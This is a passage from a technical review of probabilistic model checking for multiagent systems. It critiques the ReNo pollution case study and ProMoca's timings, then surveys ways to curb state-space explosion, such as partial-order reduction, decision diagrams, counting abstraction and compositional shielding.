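With w = 1, the norms would have no effect, and each action would have probability 1/3. With w = 100, the company would choose low output with probability 0.98. No weight reduces the probability of an action to exactly 0.

The published equation differs slightly from this calculation. It turns the scores into probabilities for each norm separately and then multiplies them, which in the example gives 16/81, 4/81 and 4/81. These add up to only about 0.30. The paper's proof that the sum is always 1 swaps a sum and a product, which is valid only for a single norm. The paper also mentions converting the results into a probability distribution, so the program presumably divides by the total at the end.

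One of the paper's illustrations also conflicts with the equation. It compares one action, which meets a commitment with probability 1 and a prohibition with probability 0.1, with another, which meets them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. According to the text, ReNo selects the first action. But with equal weights above 1, the equation ranks the second higher, because its probabilities add up to 1.3, compared with 1.1 for the first.

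### From the rules to a PRISM model

A state in the paper's sample model records whose turn it is, how much equipment exists and how high pollution is. The companies take turns and share the equipment and pollution counters, so one company's output can help fulfil the other's commitment and use up the other's pollution limit.

The translation divides each range of outcomes into steps. With a step size of 10, an output of 50 to 100 units has six possible values, and with a step size of 20 it has three. Each outcome needs a probability, which in practice would come from past records. Mahala and colleagues generated the probabilities at random for their experiments. The program multiplies the probability of choosing an action by the probability of its outcome. If CompanyNear chooses low output with probability 2/3 and one outcome of low output has probability 0.3, the model moves to the corresponding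 state with probability 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2.

The choice probabilities change with every state, and PRISM's modelling language cannot call an outside function to compute them. ReNo therefore builds the model through PRISM's Java interface.

The resulting model leaves no choices open, so it is a Markov chain, even though the paper's queries use `Pmin`. Mahala (2021), *RE: Filter Property Specification*, a question to PRISM's developers, includes PRISM's output for a similar pollution model. The output gives the model's type as MDP but shows 14,125 states and 14,125 choices, one per state. The "minimum" probabilities in the study are therefore the probabilities that result if the companies choose as the formula assumes, not worst cases.

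ReNo assumes that norms influence the companies, which gives a more useful answer than a true worst case would. If the model left the companies' choices open, the minimum probability of producing 200 units would be an uninformative 0, because both companies could do nothing forever.

### Reaching the production target

The production requirement is an until formula with a step bound:

```
Pmin=? [ (pollution<=70) U<=6 (PPE>=200) ]
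```

`PPE` stands for personal protective equipment. Mahala and colleagues checked the formula for the original rules and for two revisions that raise the commitments to the hospital:

| Commitments | Within six steps | With a longer deadline |
|---|---|---|
| both companies: 100 units | 0.69 | 0.73 within ten steps |
| CompanyNear: 200, CompanyFar: 100 | 0.69 | 0.77 within eight steps |
| both companies: 200 units | 0.75 | |

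Only the last set of rules meets the requirement as stated, and only just. A published value of 0.75 could be rounded from anything between 0.745 and 0.755, so rounding alone could determine whether the rules meet the requirement.

Raising CompanyNear's commitment to 200 lowers the probability of success for deadlines shorter than six steps. Mahala and colleagues attribute this to extra pollution from CompanyFar's higher commitment, but CompanyFar's commitment has not changed at that point. The choice formula suggests another cause, since it scores each action only by its immediate result and no single action can produce 200 units. All three actions therefore score 0 for the new commitment at the start, and it has no influence on the choice. The old commitment gave high output a score of 0.5, because half of high output's range is above 100. Once 100 units exist, the new commitment favours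 production over doing nothing, and the old one no longer does.

Instead of changing the rules, the stakeholders can relax the requirement. Under the original rules, the probability of meeting it within six steps rises to 0.97 if they need only 140 units, and to 0.92 if they still want 200 but accept up to 90 ppm. With both changes, the paper reports a probability of 1 and describes the requirement as certain to be met. Under the published formula, this figure must be rounded, because there is always some chance that both companies do nothing for six steps.

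### Recovering from high pollution

The main new idea in ReNo is the resilience requirement, which concerns recovery after something has gone wrong. It has the form:

```
"bad" => P>=p [ F<=k "good" ]
```

In plain words, from any bad state, the system reaches a good one within k steps with probability at least p. In the case study, a state is bad if pollution is at 180 ppm or more and good if it is at 100 or less. The companies have five steps to recover. Mahala and colleagues ran two queries:

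```
filter(print, Pmin=? [ F<=5 pollution<=100 ], pollution>=180)

Pmin=? [ G<=7 ( pollution>=180 => P>=1 [ F<=5 pollution<=100 ] ) ]
```

They report 1.0 for the first, which they interpret as the minimum probability of recovery from a highly polluted state. For the second, they report 0.43 under the original rules, below the required 0.75.

These two results contradict each other if both describe the same model. If recovery were certain from every highly polluted state, the "if … then" statement in the second query would be true in every state, so the query would return 1.

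The explanation is probably the word `print`. According to PRISM's manual, a print filter lists the values for the selected states in the log but does not change the result of the query, which is the value for the initial state. The code in the paper's appendix starts with pollution at 0. That is already below 100, so the formula is true immediately and has probability 1. The query that would answer the question uses `min`:

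```
filter(min, Pmin=? [ F<=5 pollution<=100 ], pollution>=180)
```

Under the original rules, the query must return 0 if the system can reach 180 ppm, because no action lowers pollution. Mahala ran a query of this kind on the similar model in 2021, with a limit of 200 ppm and 16 steps to recover, and PRISM returned 0.0.

Recovery from 180 ppm is impossible under the original rules, so the second query is true only of runs that never reach 180 ppm. The 0.43 is therefore the probability that pollution stays below 180 ppm for seven steps, not the probability of recovery.

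### Cleaner actions and new commitments

To improve recovery, Mahala and colleagues gave each company a new action that produces 50 to 100 units and lowers pollution by 0 to 0.6 ppm per unit. They also had each company commit to the regulator to bring pollution down to 40 ppm if it reaches 90 ppm. With these changes, the result of the second query rises from 0.43 to 0.89, which meets the requirement.

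The revised system can recover from 180 ppm, but still not with certainty, because both companies may do nothing for five steps. The inner formula `P>=1` is therefore false in every highly polluted state, as before. The 0.89 is again the probability of staying below 180 ppm, so the improvement it shows within the model is in preventing high pollution.

The results for other pollution levels fit this reading. When the bad states begin at 240 ppm instead of 180, the probability rises from 0.43 to 0.73 under the original rules and from 0.89 to 0.98 under the revised ones. A level of 240 ppm should be harder to recover from than 180, but it is easier to avoid.

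A better query would put the threshold on recovery itself, in a nested formula like the one for compliance after activation:

```
P>=1 [ G<=7 ( pollution>=180 => P>=0.75 [ F<=5 pollution<=100 ] ) ]
```

The published results do not settle whether the revised rules meet this requirement.

Some of the figures for different periods cannot be right either. Under the original rules, the paper gives these probabilities for the second query:

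| Steps | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.3 |

Every run that satisfies a condition for six steps also satisfies it for five, so the probability cannot rise from 0.69 for five steps to 0.73 for six. The two values may be in the wrong order, or they may have been copied by mistake from the production target under the original rules, for which the paper reports the same two numbers. If they were copied, the correct values are unknown, and the original rules might meet the threshold of 0.75 for a period of five or six steps, although the paper concludes that they fail even with a shorter period.

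The effect of the new commitments is also unclear, because the revision adds them together with the cleaner actions. The choice formula suggests that they do very little. The cleaner action lowers pollution by at most 0.6 × 100 = 60 ppm, so no single action can bring it down to 40 ppm from above 100 ppm. Since the scores cover only the next action, the commitment gives no action an advantage above 100 ppm. It can influence the companies only between 90 and 100 ppm. A run with the new actions but without the new commitments would show whether the regulator needs the commitments.

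### What the model assumes about real firms

A study like this can show which change to the rules helps most within the model and reveal side effects that a designer might overlook, such as the weaker early results after CompanyNear's commitment went up. But the probabilities of the outcomes are random numbers, so we can't draw conclusions about real factories from a value such as 0.69. The paper does not show whether the ranking of the rules would stay the same with other probabilities.

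The study also cannot show how firms would respond to a new rule, because their response is an input to the model. Mahala, Kafali and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Normative Approach for Resilient Multiagent Systems*, mention that a company that breaks the pollution limit may be fined or lose its permit, but the model contains no inspections, fines or profits. Instead, the modeller chooses the weight w to represent all of them. A real company might prefer high output if the profit exceeds the expected fine, or it might wait for the other company to produce the equipment. The new action also has no cost in the model, although the 2024 summary notes that cleaner production is more expensive.

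The main alternative to model checking is simulation, which Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) used in *Desen* to compare sets of norms in a hospital emergency. Mahala and colleagues see a trade-off between realism and formal guarantees. A researcher can simulate agents with many different strategies but gets no formal guarantee, while model checking gives exact results for a simpler model.

Exactness matters less for ReNo's production target than this comparison suggests. About 7,000 simulated runs would estimate a probability near 0.75 to within one percentage point, and the random inputs introduce far more uncertainty than that. Model checking has a clearer advantage for recovery because it can compute the probability of recovery from each highly polluted state, including those a simulation would rarely visit.

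### Bargaining over a price

*Uncertain Agent Verification through Probabilistic Model-Checking*, an earlier case study by Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge, also builds agents' choices into a Markov chain, but its agents have directly opposed interests. A buyer and a seller take turns making offers for a single item. The buyer starts low and the seller starts high, and both gradually concede until they agree or reach a deadline of 20 turns. An agent always accepts an offer at least as good as its own next offer, and may accept a worse one with a probability that depends on the price.

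PRISM computes the probability of agreement at each possible price x with this query:

```
P=? [ true U (agreement & PURCHASE=x) ]
```

Running it for every price gives the full distribution, and from that the expected price. A similar query gives the distribution of the time to agreement. With prices from 1 to 1,000 and players who concede by a fixed amount each turn, Ballarini and colleagues report these expected prices:

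| Buyer's concession | Seller's concession | Expected price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 498 |
| 50 | 50 | 499 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 692 |
| 100 | 10 | 804 |

A player who concedes more slowly than the other gets a better price. A player who is less willing to accept poor offers also gets a better expected price, but the negotiation takes slightly longer.

The exact prices are doubtful because they do not fit the paper's acceptance probabilities. Under those probabilities, the seller would accept an offer of 11 with probability 0.4, while the buyer would accept 990 with probability only 0.05, so if both conceded by 10 per turn, the average price would be far below 498. The general finding is more robust, because slow concession is also the better strategy when the acceptance probabilities treat the two players alike. The same researchers show this in *Alternating Offers Protocol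 (Rubinstein)*, a page on PRISM's website that includes the source code.

If both players slow down, however, reducing their concessions from 100 to 10 per turn, the expected price hardly changes and they take longer to agree. A Markov chain fixes both strategies in advance, so each model covers only one combination of strategies. To find which pace each player would choose in response to the other, a modeller would need a stochastic game of the kind Parker describes.

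## How fast the state space grows with more agents and commitments

Most of the models so far have had only two or three agents. Real contracts can involve dozens of agents and commitments, and each one can multiply the number of states. State-space explosion is this exponential growth in the number of states as a modeller adds variables or interacting components. The methods for computing a probability take time polynomial in the number of states, so if that number grows exponentially with the number of agents, the computation time can too.

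### Multiplying the states

If n agents act independently and each has k states, their joint model has kⁿ states. Günay and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each take two actions in a fixed order. Each agent passes through three stages, so the joint model has 3 × 3 = 9 states. The number grows quickly with more agents:

| Agents | 3 states each | 10 states each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 100 |
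| 5 | 243 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 10²⁰ |

Shared variables multiply the number of states further. If two agents with three states each also share a stock of 0 to 10 items, the model has up to 9 × 11 = 99 states. A second shared variable with the same range raises the maximum to 1,089.

These products are upper limits because some combinations never occur. In the PRISM manual's example of two processes sharing a resource, a guard prevents both from using it at once, so the system can reach only eight of the nine combinations.

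With commitments, the reachable states can be a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Each commitment has eight possible states, and the simpler version of the twelve-month engine contract has 24 monthly commitments, so there are 8²⁴ ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations. But ProMoca checked this contract in about four minutes, so it can't have created a state for every combination, although the paper describes a translation procedure that does. Most combinations are impossible, since the commitment for one month of a subscription opens only after the previous month's has ended.

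The number of transitions can also grow quickly when agents act simultaneously. If ten agents each have two possible next states, each joint state leads to at most 20 others when they act one at a time, but up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when they all move at once. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual ways of storing transitions work well when each state has few successors but scale less well when it has many.

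### Parallel and sequential transactions

Suppose a merchant's transaction with one customer has five states. If he serves ten customers in parallel, the model has up to 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million states. If he serves them one after another, it needs only 10 × 5 = 50, because each state records just which customer he is serving and how far that transaction has got.

This saving depends on earlier transactions no longer mattering. If the model has to remember whether each earlier customer paid, there are two versions of the second transaction, four of the third, and so on. The total is then

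5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 5 × 1,023 = 5,115.

This is still far fewer states than in the parallel case, but the number roughly doubles with each added customer, so growth is again exponential. The engine contract is of this kind because a missed service raises the risk of engine failure in later months.

### ProMoca's timings from 2016

Günay and colleagues measured how long ProMoca and PRISM took to check compliance in four examples:

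- **Basic engine contract:** The manufacturer always has spare parts. There are four basic commitments and two more for each month.
- **Engine contract with suppliers:** The manufacturer depends on suppliers for parts, which adds a third commitment for each month.
- **NetBill:** A merchant deals with up to ten customers in parallel, with three commitments for each transaction.
- **Insurance claims:** The Irish car insurer AGFIL works with a call center and a consultant and processes up to 100 claims one after another. The protocol has three commitments.

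They used a PC with a 3.0 GHz Intel i7 processor and 8 GB of memory, stopped any check that took longer than 1,200 seconds, and averaged each time over thirty runs. These are the times in seconds for the engine contracts:

| Months | Basic: ProMoca | Basic: PRISM | With suppliers: ProMoca | With suppliers: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.42 | 1.32 | 3.62 | 27.68 |
| 7 | 1.33 | 7.35 | 17.01 | 591.36 |
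| 8 | 3.76 | 33.68 | 85.56 | over 1,200 |
| 9 | 9.81 | 175.81 | 365.82 | over 1,200 |
| 10 | 27.86 | over 1,200 | – | – |
| 11 | 84.49 | over 1,200 | – | – |
| 12 | 242.37 | over 1,200 | – | – |

In the basic contract, each added month multiplies ProMoca's time by about 2.9 and PRISM's by about 5.1. At that rate, PRISM would have finished the ten-month contract in about 900 seconds, within the time limit. It timed out, so the tenth month must have multiplied its time by at least 6.8. The computer may have run short of memory, but the paper doesn't report memory use.

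Adding the suppliers raises ProMoca's growth factor to about 4.8 per month. Günay and colleagues write that ProMoca could also check the full twelve months of this version, given enough time and resources. If the trend continued, that check would take about 11 hours.

The other two examples show the difference between parallel and sequential composition:

| Example | ProMoca (seconds) | PRISM (seconds) |
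|---|---|---|
| NetBill, 5 customers in parallel | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| NetBill, 10 customers in parallel | 0.31 | 32.23 |
| Insurance, 50 claims in sequence | 0.030 | 4.197 |
| Insurance, 100 claims in sequence | 0.087 | 11.384 |

Doubling the number of claims nearly triples both tools' running time. Doubling the number of parallel customers makes PRISM take about 270 times as long and ProMoca about 30 times as long. ProMoca's running time was still roughly doubling with each added customer when the test reached ten, although Günay and colleagues present the ten-customer result as evidence that the tool is practical. If that growth continued, 30 customers would take almost four days, and many online shops have more than 30 customers at once.

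### Limits of the comparison with PRISM

ProMoca was faster in every case the paper reports. But Günay and colleagues designed it for this task, and they also had to write the PRISM models they compared it with. They describe modelling commitments in a general-purpose tool as difficult and error-prone, so a more experienced PRISM user might have produced faster models.

PRISM's speed and memory use can also depend on its settings. According to *Computation engines*, a page of its manual, PRISM has four main engines, which store models differently and can vary widely in both speed and memory use. For three of them, the order of the variables in the model also affects performance. The account of the experiment doesn't specify the engine or the variable order.

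The paper also omits the number of states, so readers can't tell how much of ProMoca's advantage came from building a smaller model and how much from processing each state faster. The running times give some indication. PRISM takes about 120 times as long as ProMoca for 40 insurance claims and 130 times as long for 100, so the two tools scale almost equally well there. But the ratio rises from 3 at six months to 18 at nine in the basic engine contract, and from about 12 at five customers to 104 at ten in NetBill. This pattern fits Günay and colleagues' explanation that ProMoca uses partial-order reduction, which avoids exploring equivalent orders of independent events.

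The paper gives times only for compliance and reports that those for goal satisfaction were similar. These times are ten years old, and current versions of PRISM could well be faster on the same contracts. The 2026 release, for example, computes end components faster and with less memory, and checking the compliance formula depends on this step. But a faster tool would not extend the limit by much, because with a factor of 5.1 per month, a tenfold speed-up allows only 1.4 more months in the same time.

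### How large a model current tools can handle

PRISM's website suggests that its default engine can normally handle 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC. Memory is the main limit. The engine stores two to four arrays, each holding one 8-byte number per state, so the arrays alone need up to 3.2 GB for 10⁸ states and 32 GB for 10⁹.

Another engine stores the whole calculation as decision diagrams, a compressed format that keeps only one copy of each repeated part of a model. It has handled 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ states in some case studies. But its performance is much less predictable, and it often does badly when a model contains many different probabilities.

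If each agent has ten states, eight independent agents have 10⁸ joint states and eleven have 10¹¹. A model checker that handles a thousand times as many states can therefore handle only three more agents.

The number of states also doesn't reliably predict how long a check takes. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that PRISM can read compact descriptions of models with tens of millions of states in seconds. When they listed the states of a random model one by one in the PRISM language, the tool read 10,000 states in seconds but could not read 100,000 within an hour.

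The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. In another test, Storm took less than three seconds to build a model of an attack on Bitcoin and reduce it to 7,551 states. The tool mcsta then computed the answer to a question about the model in 13 seconds, whereas Storm's algorithm had produced no answer after two minutes.

The best methods in the 2026 comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues solved 77 of the 80 problems, with 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory for each run. This high success rate does not show how far the tools scale, because the researchers left out problems that none of the methods in a preliminary test could solve within two minutes. Most of the problems also came from a collection that the researchers had restricted to models both tools could build within five minutes. The study found that two implementations of the same algorithm could differ as much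 in speed as two different algorithms, which is another reason for caution about the 2016 comparison.

Graphics processors can speed up part of the work. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) compares Storm and PRISM with a new tool, MOPMC, on queries with several objectives. On one of the three models, MOPMC's graphics-processor version was consistently faster than the other tools, especially at larger sizes. However, according to the paper, the preliminary analysis of which states can reach which others may take longer than the repeated calculations that follow. The paper also reports that researchers have tested tools far more thoroughly with increasing numbers of states than with increasing numbers of objectives. For an agent with many commitments, growth in the number of objectives may matter just as much.

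These results do not directly update ProMoca's timings, because they concern other models. The most recent tool competition does not update them either. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* reports that the 2023 edition turned to newer kinds of problem for which tools were only starting to appear.

### Why 24 agents can be easier than ten

Mahala and colleagues also tested how ReNo scales, using larger versions of their model of manufacturers under pollution rules, again with three actions for each agent. They used PRISM 4.6.1 on a PC with a 3.6 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory:

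| Agents | States | Transitions | Building the model (seconds) | Checking the property (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100,394 | 961,958 | 265 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 143,266 | 1,316,691 | 452 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 147,633 | 1,331,552 | 463 | 17.1 |
| 16 | 308,512 | 2,931,077 | 1,377 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 319,938 | 3,050,028 | 1,443 | 21.7 |
| 24 | 340,511 | 3,252,277 | 1,546 | 31.9 |

Six times as many agents produce only 3.4 times as many states. If the 20 additional agents were independent and had just two states each, they would multiply the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. The table doesn't show the state-space explosion that Mahala and colleagues report.

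This is probably because the agents have almost no state of their own. A new agent shares the existing counters for equipment and pollution, and adds only one value to the variable that records whose turn it is. The number of states can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of agents, as long as the range of the counters stays the same. Only one agent acts at a time, and the average number of transitions per state stays between 9.0 and 9.6 in all six models, which fits this explanation.

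The number of agents does not explain the whole pattern, though. Going from 8 to 12 agents increases the number of states by only 3 per cent, while going from 12 to 16 more than doubles it. The models may have differed in the possible outcomes of actions, which determine the counter values that can occur.

Sharing the counters keeps the model small, but the model then records only how much equipment exists, not who made it, so it can't show whether a particular company produced the 100 units it promised. To check each company's compliance, the model would need a separate counter for each one. With only 20 possible values per counter, 24 companies would have 20²⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10³¹ combinations. ReNo's table therefore shows that a model can include many agents when the requirement concerns only their combined effect, such as total pollution, but not that a tool could check 24 agents' individual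 commitments.

Building the largest model took almost 26 minutes, whereas checking it took 32 seconds. The building time includes ReNo's calculation of the choice probabilities in every state and the conversion of the model into PRISM's decision diagrams. Since these probabilities vary between states, the model probably contains many different numbers and compresses poorly. Mahala and colleagues report only the total building time, so it is unclear which part was slowest.

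Models other than ReNo's can also be slow to build. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the total time to obtain and check a model, starting either from a description in a modelling language or from a file that already listed all its states in their binary format. Starting from the file was consistently faster, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, so in those cases nearly all the time had gone into building the model. The running times in Hartmanns and colleagues' comparison exclude this step, so for a model like ReNo's they would cover only the shorter part of the work.

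## Ways to reduce the state space and what each gives up

When each added agent multiplies the number of states, faster computers and algorithms let a tool check only a few more agents. Larger gains require leaving out most of the states, storing them compactly, or avoiding listing them at all. Each method gives something up, usually the ability to check some kinds of property or some precision in the answer.

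### Exploring one order of events

Günay and colleagues illustrate partial-order reduction with a seller waiting for goods from two providers, each with an active commitment to him. After the first delivery, the system is in a state where only one commitment is fulfilled, and which one depends on who delivered first. Both orders end in the same state, so a tool that only has to check the final state can explore just one order. This saves one state out of four. With ten such commitments there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of "active" and "fulfilled", but a single order passes through only 11 of them.

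The tool has to recognise independent commitments without first building the full model. Günay and colleagues use two conditions that it can check locally. Suppose that it wants to explore only the events of commitment c for now:

- No event that may occur now may bring c into a state that is a precondition for an event affecting another commitment.
- No event that affects c but cannot occur yet may have the state of another commitment as a precondition.

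In the aircraft-engine contract, commitments c-2 (keep the engine running) and c-3 (repair it and pay a penalty) fail the first condition because violating c-2 activates c-3.

In 2015 Günay and colleagues measured the effect on a trading protocol. They combined several copies of it, each with its own buyer and provider but all with the same seller, and checked whether the seller conforms:

| Copies | States, full | States, reduced | Seconds, full | Seconds, reduced |
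|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 421 | 188 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 8,117 | 1,001 | 0.356 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 5,102 | 7.676 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 25,000 | 238.8 | 0.559 |

With five copies, memory use also fell from about 3.6 GB to 48 MB. But the reduced model still grows exponentially. Each added copy multiplies its states by about 5, compared with about 20 for the full model. At that rate, the reduced model would reach 3.1 million states with eight copies, so the reduction allows three more copies for the same number of states.

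The remaining growth probably comes from chance. A buyer may pay or refuse, and a provider may deliver or fail. These outcomes lead to different final states whatever the order of events, which would explain the factor of 5 if each copy can end in about five ways.

Größer, Norman and colleagues, in *On Reduction Criteria for Probabilistic Reward Models*, give general conditions for MDPs. When the tool explores only some of the actions in a state, the following must hold:

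1. The chosen actions do not change any label that the formula uses.
2. On every path of the full model, one of the chosen actions occurs before any other action that depends on them.
3. Every cycle in the reduced model contains a state in which the tool explores all actions. Otherwise it could postpone an action forever.
4. The tool has chosen a single action, and that action has no random outcome.

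The reduced model then satisfies the same PCTL formulas as the full one, except possibly those that contain the operator X ("next"). Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2004), in *Partial Order Reduction for Probabilistic Systems*, had already applied the method to LTL, for which a weaker version of the fourth condition is enough.

This reduction can change results about deadlines and costs. Suppose a merchant has to hand over a parcel and file a receipt, in either order, and each takes one step. If the tool explores only the order with the receipt first, the earliest possible handover moves from step 1 to step 2, while the latest stays at step 2. In general, if no cost is negative, the four conditions preserve the highest expected cost and the lowest probability of meeting a deadline, but not the lowest expected cost or the highest probability. The reduction is therefore safe for checking a compliance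 threshold with a deadline, which concerns the worst case, but it may give a wrong answer about how fast an agent could succeed or at how low a cost.

To preserve both the minimum and maximum values, Größer and colleagues require the single chosen action to add nothing to the quantity being measured. If every action counts as a step towards a deadline, no action meets this requirement and the reduction removes no states. Dependence between agents also limits the reduction. In their example of two processes that compete for a shared resource, the model shrinks only from 16 states to 10.

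### Storing the states in a decision diagram

One of PRISM's engines compresses the model into a decision diagram, which keeps all the states. The tool encodes each state as a row of bits. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about these bits, always in the same order, and the answers lead to a value, such as a probability. The tool stores identical parts of the graph only once.

If 20 agents are each either idle or busy, there are 524,288 states in which an even number are idle. A decision diagram can represent this set with only 39 yes-or-no questions, because after each agent it has to record only whether the number of idle agents so far is even or odd.

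*Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) compares decision diagrams with explicit storage, which lists the states one by one, in PRISM-games. These are three of the results, with times in seconds:

| Game | States | Nodes in diagram | Building: diagram / explicit | Checking: diagram / explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| investors, 3 players | 2,041,690 | 22,191 | 0.1 / 23.4 | 22.8 / 125.3 |
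| investors, 4 players | 14,569,251 | 23,779 | 0.2 / out of memory | 62.9 / – |
| task scheduling, 2 players | 9,623,138 | 39,349 | 4.6 / 169.2 | 6,636 / 1,934 |

Adding a fourth player multiplies the number of states by seven but enlarges the diagram by only 7 per cent, because the players follow similar rules. The scheduling game also has a small diagram, but checking it with the diagram takes more than three times as long as with explicit storage. This is probably because value iteration gives many states different values, so the diagram storing them has few repeated parts. Across all the games in the study, diagrams were always faster at finding the states with probability 0 or 1, while explicit storage was usually faster at the value iteration that follows.

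Using decision diagrams doesn't reduce precision or limit which properties can be checked, but their speed is hard to predict. Parker adds that it is unclear how to use them for games in which players move at the same time, because the tool then has to solve matrix games.

### Counting identical agents

If ten customers behave in exactly the same way, it often matters only how many of them have paid, not which ones. The model can then replace the individual customers with counters, one for each state a customer can be in. For example, if three identical couriers each deliver with probability 0.9, using counters reduces the eight possible results to four: three deliveries with probability 0.729, two with 0.243, one with 0.027 and none with 0.001.

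For n agents with k states each, the number of combinations falls from kⁿ to the binomial coefficient C(n + k − 1, k − 1):

| Agents | States each | Individual agents | Counters only | Counters plus one individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 66 | 165 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.5 billion | 231 | 630 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 92,378 | 486,200 |
| 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 10 million | 69 million |

For a fixed k, the number of states now grows only polynomially with the number of agents. No other exact method in this section slows the growth as much.

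The model does not record which agent is which. It can give the probability that at least one of ten customers never receives a parcel, but not the probability that a particular customer never does. One remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to keep one agent as an individual and count the rest. *Chiefly Symmetric* (2012) does this for processes that compete for a lock in an operating system. Because all the processes behave alike, a result for that one holds for each of the others. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) similarly proves, for a logic without probabilities, that a formula about every group of identical agents is true exactly when it is true of one such group.

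In *Analyzing Multi-agent Systems with Probabilistic Model Checking Approach*, Song, Hao and colleagues study a game in which 3 to 10 players each pick one of 2 to 4 actions and want to spread out as evenly as possible. Their model counts how many players pick each action instead of recording each player's choice. Ten players with four actions have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments but only 286 possible sets of counts. The players all start with the same action and follow a fixed random rule. With eight players and four actions, they settle into an even division with probability 1, after 3.73 rounds on average. With nine players, they reach the most even division possible after 2.04 rounds on average, but the probability that they stay there forever is 0. In all the reported cases, the players settle only if they can divide equally or if there are more actions than players.

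The study also reports a probability of 0.14 that the nine players leave the most even division after reaching it. This may be the probability of leaving in the next round, since the probability of ever leaving must be 1 if the players never settle. The paper gives no state counts or running times, so it does not show how much the counting reduced either.

Counting works only if the agents are identical. If a merchant believes that some customers pay with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.5, the model needs separate counters for the two groups, and the two groups' state counts multiply. PRISM has a built-in version of the method, but according to *Chiefly Symmetric*, it applies only to completely indistinguishable components.

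### Checking agents one at a time

Compositional checking never builds the joint model. Instead, the tool checks each agent separately, under assumptions about what the others guarantee. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, explain the method with a sender, a channel and a receiver. A message should arrive with probability at least 0.7, and the proof has three parts:

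1. The sender faces a collision with probability below 0.1.
2. If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
3. If the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

Each part concerns one component. If each of the three components has 1,000 states, the joint model could have a billion, while the separate models have 3,000 in total. The second and third parts are multi-objective queries, because the tool must consider only strategies under which the assumption holds.

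The engine manufacturer could use the same method. If its first supplier guarantees to deliver parts on time with probability at least 0.8, the manufacturer can show, without a model of the supplier's factory, that it completes a service on time with probability at least 0.942. But this is only a lower bound, so if the supplier is more reliable than it guarantees, the manufacturer may meet a threshold of 0.95 without being able to prove it.

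Mertens and colleagues extend the method to models with unknown probabilities, so that a result holds for every value in a given range. This would suit an agent that knows only roughly how reliable its partners are. The paper develops the theory and reports no running times.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, do report times, for a line of cars, each following the one in front. They compute shields, filters that block any action that could lead to an unsafe state. The distance between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Each car sees only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, and every second it chooses to brake, accelerate or keep its speed.

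A first attempt to give each car its own shield, with no assumptions, worked only for the last car in the line, because no other car can prevent the car behind from hitting it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind will not crash into it, which makes a shield possible for every car. The shield of the car behind guarantees that this assumption holds.

With the full maximum distance of 200 metres, computing one joint shield for three cars was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours, while a separate shield took 6.5 seconds. When the researchers lowered the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. Since all the cars follow the same rules, the researchers reused the 200-metre separate shield for a line of ten cars.

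Someone has to find the right assumptions, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) refers to several methods that learn assumptions automatically, but Parker considered progress on assume-guarantee methods in probabilistic model checking still limited. The reasoning also must not be circular. If each of two agents is shown to behave correctly only when the other does, both could still misbehave. Brorholt and colleagues prevent this by ordering the agents and letting each agent's guarantee depend only on the agents before it.

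A fixed order can exclude useful cooperation. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from a situation like two robots meeting at a narrow doorway. Each can wait or enter, and the only unsafe outcome is both entering at once. If each robot may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must wait forever, but the first can enter if the second promises always to wait.

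Their method selects such promises from a finite library and certifies a whole set of promises at once, so agents can rely on each other without a fixed order. During training, the agents try the certified sets and favour those that bring the team the highest reward. The method can find the best safe behaviour only if the library contains suitable promises. Certification also uses a model of the whole environment, so it avoids less of the state-space explosion than separate checks do.

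Both kinds of shield guarantee absolute safety without using the probabilities of outcomes. A courier who loses one parcel in ten would fail such a check, even if the customer accepted that risk.

### Merging states and computing bounds

Abstraction replaces many states with fewer, coarser ones. This loses nothing when the states being merged have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. According to *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024), this technique, called bisimulation, yields the smallest model that satisfies the same formulas. But the usual algorithms need the whole state space first, so they help more with the calculation than with building the model.

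A coarser abstraction merges states that differ, so it gives a range of probabilities instead of a single value. For example, the engine manufacturer's probability of finishing a monthly service on time is 0.99 from stock, 0.942 with the first supplier and 0.7125 with the second. An abstraction that merges these three cases gives a range from 0.7125 to 0.99.

| States that the model merges | Range | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.95 |
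|---|---|---|---|
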